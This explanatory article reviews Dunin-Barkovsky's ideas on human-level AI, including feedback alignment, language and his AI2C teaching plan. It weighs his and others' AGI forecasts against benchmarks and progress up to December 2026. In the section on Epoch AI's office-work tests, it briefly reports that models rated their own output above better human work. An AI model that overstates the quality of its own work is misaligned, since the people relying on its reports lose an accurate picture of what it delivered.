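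"Proved" is too strong, because Pavlov studied the behaviour of whole animals and never specified a rule for correcting connections in a network of many layers. AlexNet learned by backpropagation, which breaks the principle's central condition because correcting a connection deep in the network requires the strengths of connections further on, which are not available at that connection. Many neuroscientists had concluded that nothing like backpropagation could happen in a brain, and if they were right, the success of deep learning was not evidence about brains.

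### Learning through a random matrix

Dunin-Barkovsky answered this by pointing to a November 2014 paper, *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, in which Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues showed that a network can learn when its errors travel back through fixed, random connections.

Suppose a network turns an input x into the activity h of a hidden layer, with h = W₀x, and then into an output y = Wh, where W₀ and W are matrices, or tables, of connection strengths. If the right output is y*, the error is e = y* − y. Correcting W is easy, because each connection needs only the activity of the neuron before it and the error of the neuron after it. Correcting W₀ also requires working out whether each hidden neuron should be more or less active. Backpropagation does this by sending the hidden layer Wᵀe, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the error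 returns through exact copies of the forward connections. A computer can do this easily, but synapses carry signals one way, so a brain would need separate return fibres whose strengths matched the forward ones and kept matching as they changed.

Lillicrap and colleagues replaced Wᵀ with a fixed random matrix B, so the hidden layer receives Be. They called the method feedback alignment.

Their smallest example has one neuron in each layer. The input, the desired output and B are all 1. W₀ starts at 0 and W at −0.5, which has the wrong sign. At each step, W₀ changes by 0.4 × Be and W by 0.4 × eh. Because the input is 1, h equals W₀.

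| Step | W₀ | W | Output | Error e | Signal under backpropagation (We) | Signal under feedback alignment (Be) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.20 | 1.20 | −0.60 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.31 | −0.27 | 1.27 | −0.39 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.71 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At first the feedback is wrong. The hidden neuron acts on the output through a negative weight, W, so it should become less active, but B makes it more active and the error grows. The correction to W is the error times the hidden activity, which B has made positive, so W rises. By step 3 W is positive, the feedback pushes the hidden neuron in the right direction, and the error falls sharply. The forward weight has adapted to the fixed feedback.

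In a larger network, Be only has to lie within 90 degrees of Wᵀe, on average, to push the hidden layer in roughly the right direction. In the experiments, the angle began near 90 degrees and soon shrank. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with 1,000 hidden neurons misclassified 2.1% of the test images after training with feedback alignment and 2.4% after backpropagation. With half of the forward and feedback connections missing, the error rate with feedback alignment was still only 2.4%.

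Later work extended the method and found limits. Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sent the error straight from the output to every hidden layer and did almost as well as backpropagation on small image tasks. *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* (2021) analysed networks with two layers of weights and found that the weights align with the random feedback only under regularization, here a penalty on large weights. It also cites others' use of the direct version to train transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

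Feedback alignment removed the strongest single reason for thinking that brains cannot learn as deep networks do, but it did not show that they do. A brain would still have to compute the error somewhere and deliver it to the right cells at the right time, and real neurons communicate in pulses rather than continuous values. Dunin-Barkowski and Shakirov added that brain chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin seem well suited to the job. They called a common mechanism "fairly plausible", though not firmly proven by experiment or theory. Yet their next paragraph opens by stating "with a high degree of confidence", and without further justification, that deep learning is what makes both biological and artificial networks smart.

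The result explains how he could turn to deep learning without giving up his interest in the brain. If brains and deep networks learn in the same way, the two approaches to AGI that he described in 2012 converge, because an engineer who improves the networks is already working with the brain's main principle.

### Why language

Dunin-Barkowski and Shakirov argued that deep learning could not fully explain human intelligence, because they believed it also works in the brains of animals that never reach that level. They attributed the difference to language, which Pavlov called the second signal system. A human brain is more than twice the size of other primates' brains, which they took to mean two or three times the computing power. They argued that language multiplies this power by joining many brains into a cluster, as a fast cable joins computers. It also gives people an "exocortex" of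 books and, later, computer memory, and people use words in private thought. Natural languages have accumulated useful features over millennia that engineers could not quickly replace, so in their view an AI should be fluent in them.

The argument explains well what language does for a society that has it, but is weaker on where language comes from. The authors think the first humans invented it, mainly because this is the simplest hypothesis. If language is an invention that runs on an ordinary primate brain, other apes should be able to learn it from people, but the paper says that attempts to teach animals "obviously failed". So human brains must differ in some further way that matters for language. The authors allow that human neural wiring "might be better", but they don't pursue the idea. This point is crucial to their programme because it determines whether adding language to an animal-level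 network is enough to reach human-level AI.

### Against roadmaps, and AI2C

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues had proposed a roadmap to AI in small, realistic steps. Dunin-Barkowski and Shakirov objected that the list of steps was very long, and that nobody could know whether it led to the goal because the goal had not been defined. Handbooks of psychology and philosophy list a vast number of human abilities, and researchers keep adding more, so a team that worked through them one at a time would never catch up. They thought it better to build something that learns how to learn.

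But they also suspected that the listed abilities rest on a few basic skills. If so, each step on a roadmap should make later ones easier, and the list would not take forever to complete. Their other objection, that a team without a definition cannot tell whether it is getting closer, is harder to answer. For their own plan, they answered it by letting people judge.

The plan was to build an Adaptive Integrator of Artificial Intelligence Competences, or AI2C (pronounced "AI double C"). The "integrator" would be a computer with cameras, microphones and touch sensors that responded through pictures and sound. The "competences" would be ready-made programs for tasks such as recognising images, which the builders would download from GitHub, a public store of software. Human operators would watch and correct the machine, and a further module, the "Adaptator", would learn to produce outputs that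 satisfied them. The machine would also keep a lifelong record of everything it had taken in and put out. Its teachers would bring it up roughly as people bring up children.

The authors added that robots that process their senses with the same trained network can learn from one another's stored experience. They compared such records to textbooks and foresaw a "robotic cultural evolution". They also proposed an annual contest in which human judges would rank AI systems by intelligence.

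They modelled the plan on ImageNet. Earlier researchers had tried to list the features of every object, whereas deep-learning systems found the features themselves from more than a million photographs that people had labelled. Similarly, people who cannot define intelligence can say whether a machine has become more intelligent. But that judgement is slower, vaguer and more open to dispute than labelling a photograph of a cat, and it doesn't show which of the machine's thousand preceding actions to change. The Adaptator has to solve that problem, but the paper neither specifies its design nor reports an experiment with it.

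The paper concluded that its strategy would "probably" give a "reasonably short way to the goal". It gave no year and no intermediate result by which anyone could check progress. Instead of the 2012 calendar, it had a section titled with a Russian proverb, which it explained as meaning that even serious enterprises can sometimes skip the planning.

### From "imminent" to unclear

His most confident statement on AI appeared on 9 December 2020 in *Toward and Beyond Human-Level AI* (Dunin-Barkowski, 2020), his solo editorial introducing four research papers. He wrote that "the era of strong AI is imminent" and that the troubles of the pandemic year were a reason to get it as soon as possible. But "imminent" alone overstates his confidence, because he conceded in the same sentence that the field's future is difficult to predict, and he ended the editorial by calling the prospects "uncertain",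 with a chance of success "soon".

He saw four promising directions. The first was the rapid growth of existing methods, for which he cited Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* and OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on researchers' understanding of a problem. The GPT-3 paper supported this with gains on many language tasks. Neither work forecasts when human-level AI will arrive, so the conclusion that it was "imminent" was Dunin-Barkovsky's own. Sutton's lesson also fits badly with the 2012 brain project.

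Another direction was new mathematics, which he had thought unnecessary in 2012. He also hoped that Lillicrap and others would find the brain's counterpart of backpropagation and so speed up machine learning. The last direction was his own plan for a machine assembled from existing AI components and taught by people.

The next editorial, *Toward and beyond human-level AI, volume II* (Dunin-Barkowski and Gorban, 2023), was more cautious. He wrote it with Alexander Gorban, a mathematician at the University of Leicester. They wrote that AI had surpassed people at many separate tasks but remained a set of specialised "gadgets". Citing surveys of researchers, they reported that it was not clear when anyone would achieve general intelligence. They added their own view that it was "not clear what can be done" to get there. It is unclear how much of this caution came from Gorban.

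They singled out the speed of learning as one of the main obstacles. People can learn from one or a few examples, which should not be enough according to classical statistics. Gorban and others had a mathematical explanation for why so few examples are sometimes enough. In a space of very many dimensions, a single flat cut can almost always separate one point from a large number of others, so a system can learn a new case from one example without disturbing the rest.

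The editorial then called a renewed effort to understand real neural mechanisms the "grand modern trend" in AI. It asked for more attention to neglected ideas about the cerebellum, Dunin-Barkovsky's old subject, including a model he had published in 2000. It noted that theorists and experimenters still disagreed about even the crude details of how the cerebellum's circuits work, although his group had claimed in 2013 to know its main principles.

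Dunin-Barkovsky and Gorban submitted the editorial on 9 December 2022, nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it came out on 6 January 2023. They mentioned neither ChatGPT nor GPT-3, which Dunin-Barkovsky had cited two years earlier. They could hardly have taken account of such a new product in a nearly finished editorial, so the omission of ChatGPT is not evidence that he had examined and dismissed it.

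Searches of the web, news and preprints up to December 2026 found no later statement by Dunin-Barkovsky on human-level AI, but they were not exhaustive and could have missed a talk or interview in Russian. He was still active in the field in 2025, as one of the five editors of *Advances in Neural Computation, Machine Learning, and Cognitive Research IX* (Kryzhanovsky, Dunin-Barkowski and colleagues, 2025), a volume of papers from the Neuroinformatics conference held in Moscow that October.

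## How his statements on AI compare with progress up to December 2026

Dunin-Barkovsky never gave a year for human-level AI, so nobody can judge whether that forecast was right. His reasons are easier to check. Between 2019 and 2023 he gave his views on what makes a machine intelligent, how people should teach it, and whether its builders need a definition, a plan or a theory of the brain, and later events bear on all of these views.

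### Deep learning

In December 2026 the strongest AI systems were all deep networks, still trained with backpropagation. His bet on deep learning was a good one as a claim about machines, though many others had made it by 2019.

He also meant it as a claim about brains, which the success of machines does less to support. *The New Associationism* (2026), a paper on what deep learning can teach us about the mind, agrees that deep learning has fulfilled the old promise of neural networks. But it credits a particular kind of network, with many layers, backpropagation and usually a specialised design such as the transformer. It therefore compares people and machines only by the general structure of their learning, and leaves open whether a brain contains anything like a transformer. At that general level the results support Pavlov, since many small adjustments evidently can add up to intelligent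 behaviour, but the stronger claim that brains and machines share a mechanism needs evidence from brains.

Brains and language models also learn from very different amounts of data. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of about 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 15 trillion words and word fragments, more than 100,000 times as much. Either brains use a better learning rule, or evolution gives them a long head start.

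### Language

This was his best prediction. The general-purpose systems of 2026 developed from language models, although much of the excitement in AI when the 2019 paper came out was about programs that played Go and video games.

Their training starts with "pretraining" on text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability p to each possible next word. Backpropagation then adjusts the connections to reduce −log p for the word that actually follows, averaged over the whole collection of text. This penalty is much smaller when the network gives the right word a probability of 1/2 than when it gives it 1/1,000. Being able to calculate helps in predicting the last line of a calculation, so the network learns skills as well as phrases. That fits the paper's description of language as a store of what earlier generations worked out.

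However, the paper was wrong about the order in which these abilities would arrive. It treated language as what would raise an animal's intelligence to the human level, but developers built machines that mastered language before they could see reliably. In 2016 Shakirov had counted vision among the abilities in which networks already matched people, and complex language and reasoning among those still missing. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Extra reasoning time helped far less with such pictures than with text.

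### Human teachers

Under the AI2C plan, people would correct a machine assembled from existing programs until it behaved like a person. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) had already shown that a version of this idea could work. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the robot trained on those predictions, so people did not have to judge every attempt. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human work. The 2019 paper did not specify this part of its "Adaptator".

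Developers of language models use the same method after pretraining. A "reward model" gives each answer a score r, and developers assume that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores two points higher than B, it has an 88% chance of being preferred. The developers fit the scores to real human choices and then train the language model to produce answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from what it learned in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues did this with about 40 contractors in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred answers from their model with 1.3 billion adjustable connections to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This result supports Dunin-Barkovsky's expectation that human steering would matter a great deal.

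But the contractors were guiding a network that had already been trained on a vast amount of text, a stage AI2C didn't have. AI2C would have joined separate programs, whereas developers now get most abilities from one large network. Today's AI agents do fetch and run other people's software, which is the "integrator" half of his plan, and they can consult records of earlier work. But the connections in their neural networks usually stay fixed after training, so they don't grow up in the way he had in mind.

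A further stage of training needs hardly any human judgement. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums with a known result or programs that must pass a test, and training reinforces the methods that succeed. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used this approach to raise a model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, without people ranking its answers. A teacher who trains a machine to behave like a human has trouble taking it beyond what the teacher can judge. Automatic proof checking avoids this limit, which probably helps to explain why mathematics has advanced so fast. Human teaching turned out to be one stage of the route, and there is little reason to think it would have been the shortest route by itself.

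### Working without a definition or a roadmap

Developers did not agree on a definition of AGI before they started or work through Mikolov's list of small steps, and the 2019 paper was right that they could do without both. They did have a measure to improve, the error in predicting text, and a fairly dependable way to reduce it, which was to use more computing. AI2C came with no comparable measure. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly trends: 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, 2.5 times as much spending, and algorithms that need only a third of the computing for the same result. The product is about 11, which they round down to tenfold growth a year.

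The lack of a definition has become a bigger problem as machines have improved. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there. Genewein and colleagues treat human-level AGI as still to come, perhaps within a decade or less. Dunin-Barkovsky's proposed annual contest would have the same problem, because its ranking would depend on what the judges value. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads overall, with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering by 167 to 164.

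Lists of abilities have also proved more useful than he thought. They may be a poor plan for building an intelligence, but they can help find out what it lacks. Kelly and colleagues sorted 500 trial questions into 23 narrow skills before they wrote their exam, which let them locate the failures.

### Whether AI needed the brain

In their 2023 editorial, Dunin-Barkowski and Gorban cited an appeal by prominent researchers who argued that building generally intelligent machines would require much more study of natural intelligence. Over the next four years, AI advanced through larger training runs, the two kinds of further training described above, and teams of agents. None of these depended on a new discovery about the brain, and ideas about the cerebellum made no visible contribution.

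One obstacle named in the editorial, learning from a few examples, had already been partly overcome. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, which Dunin-Barkovsky had cited in 2020, showed that a model can pick up a task from a handful of examples in its instructions. But the model's connections don't change, so it doesn't retain what it learned once the examples are removed.

Russian experts still see this as a problem. *Горизонты искусственного интеллекта* (2025), a foresight study by Russia's AI Alliance, drew on 32 interviews and 21 group sessions with more than 270 researchers from 36 countries. Its chapter on AGI calls for systems that keep learning without forgetting, and treats brain models as a long-term source of energy efficiency and new principles of memory. Modelling the brain and mind accounts for 19% of the promising research it lists in that field. Neuroscience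 may still help with memory or power consumption. The editorial's stronger suggestion, that general intelligence requires neuroscience, looks less plausible than it did in January 2023, although the remaining steps could still prove him right.

### The 2019 test

The definition he endorsed in 2019 was an intelligence "not weaker than any human intelligence", with human experts as the jury. Read literally, this is very strict, because a machine fails if the jury can find one person whose intelligence is stronger.

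Mathematicians on such a jury would struggle to find that person in their own field. In June 2026 the best model still got only six or seven of ten research-level problems right (Howlett, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, 2026). On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method. In November, AI was used to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers.

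AI also did well at planning a business. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, told Fable 5.2 to launch one that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments were funding or designing, before the projects went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan by the end of a semester, though Fable estimated the chance of success at only 20% to 40%.

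Tests on ordinary office work gave the opposite result. Epoch AI tested models on its own tasks, such as graphic design and research planning, and staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. In October the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, in November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 scored about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the key findings, and they rated their own output above better human work.

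These results do not conflict much, because Mollick asked for a demonstration and did not test whether Fable could run the business, while Epoch's graders judged whether a finished piece of work was good enough to use. Mollick saw a similar weakness when he asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but had not detected any of them itself.

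The jury would also have to consider lapses on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when credit required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The exam overstates how often models fail in daily use, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. People also make mistakes, so human level is below 100%, but a person who can count the steaming mugs in one picture can generally do the same in a slightly different one.

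By the 2019 definition, the models of late 2026 were not at the human level, and one competent Epoch employee is enough of a counterexample to show this. No human would meet the definition either, since nobody matches the best mathematician, the best designer and the best novelist at once, and a jury might reasonably prefer a less strict standard.

### Other people's dates

Ray Kurzweil has made a riskier forecast. Asked in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013) when people could build a functioning artificial brain, he answered that he had "consistently said 2029". In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), he gave the same year for computers that match people in the areas where people still led. In the same feature, the psychologist Gary Marcus said it could take 20 to 50 years for machines to read and reason about new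 situations as fluently as people, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said machines as intelligent and conscious as humans were well over 100 years away.

AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The typical answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, about 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The answers depended heavily on the wording, and when AI Impacts asked in 2023 about automating every occupation, the typical answer was 2116.

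Leaders of the field now expect a much shorter wait. The Free Press Journal's *‘It's Soon’* (2026) reported in October that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives ‘Minimal AGI’ before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Both men lead a company that sells AI, but Legg's 2011 forecast shows that his view is not new.

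| Forecaster | Year of forecast | What was to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2011 | AGI | most likely 2025, mean 2028 |
| Shakirov | 2016 | superhuman AI | "reasonably possible" in 2021–2026 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2061 |
| Kurzweil | 2017 | computers that match people where people still lead | by 2029 |
| Marcus | 2017 | human fluency in reading and reasoning | 2037–2067 |
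| Dunin-Barkovsky | 2020 | strong AI | "imminent" |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Hassabis | 2026 | AGI | 2028–2029 |
| Legg | 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | over 50% before 2028 |

If Hassabis is right, human-level AI will have arrived eight or nine years after Dunin-Barkovsky called it "imminent". His forecast would then be closer than the researchers' typical answer at the time, but "imminent" could just as well have meant four years or fifteen. Kurzweil gave a date, 2029, that can be proved wrong, so he deserves more credit if it proves right.

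Russian experts are more reserved. The AI Alliance's study predicts that AGI will emerge from several converging lines of research rather than a single leap. It forecasts the fastest progress over three to five years in AI agents and continual learning, with brain models further off, and its AGI chapter gives no date for AGI. Yevgeny Kuznetsov, who runs the management company of a venture fund set up by the nuclear corporation Rosatom, discussed the merging of human and machine intelligence, which is closer to the 2045 movement's hopes. In TASS's *Direct AI-human integration unlikely before mid-century*, he called this merging inevitable but thought a deep connection between brains and AI impossible before 2050–60. His forecast concerns implants and their acceptance by society, and a machine could reach the human level long before then.

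### Shakirov's window

Shakirov finished his review in May 2016, so his ten years ended in May 2026, or in December on a generous count. By then, no AI was superhuman across the board, and none would have satisfied the 2019 jury. Fable 5.2 came close to meeting Mollick's definition, but it came out in November, so it counts only under the December deadline. Shakirov's forecast was correct if human-level AI means answering most written questions better than a typical person, but he plainly meant more than that.

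He had called superhuman AI "reasonably possible" by then, and its absence doesn't refute that. He gave human-level AI a "reasonably high probability" within the same five to ten years, and the near miss counts somewhat against this stronger claim. He was still far closer than the typical researcher in the survey of the same year. His short-term forecast was less accurate. He thought it "quite probable" that chatbots would write reasonable stories and answer with common sense before the end of 2016, but ChatGPT appeared six years later. But he had also suggested combining chatbots with reinforcement learning, the method of trial and reward behind AlphaGo, and developers later did this when they trained language models on human preferences and checkable problems.
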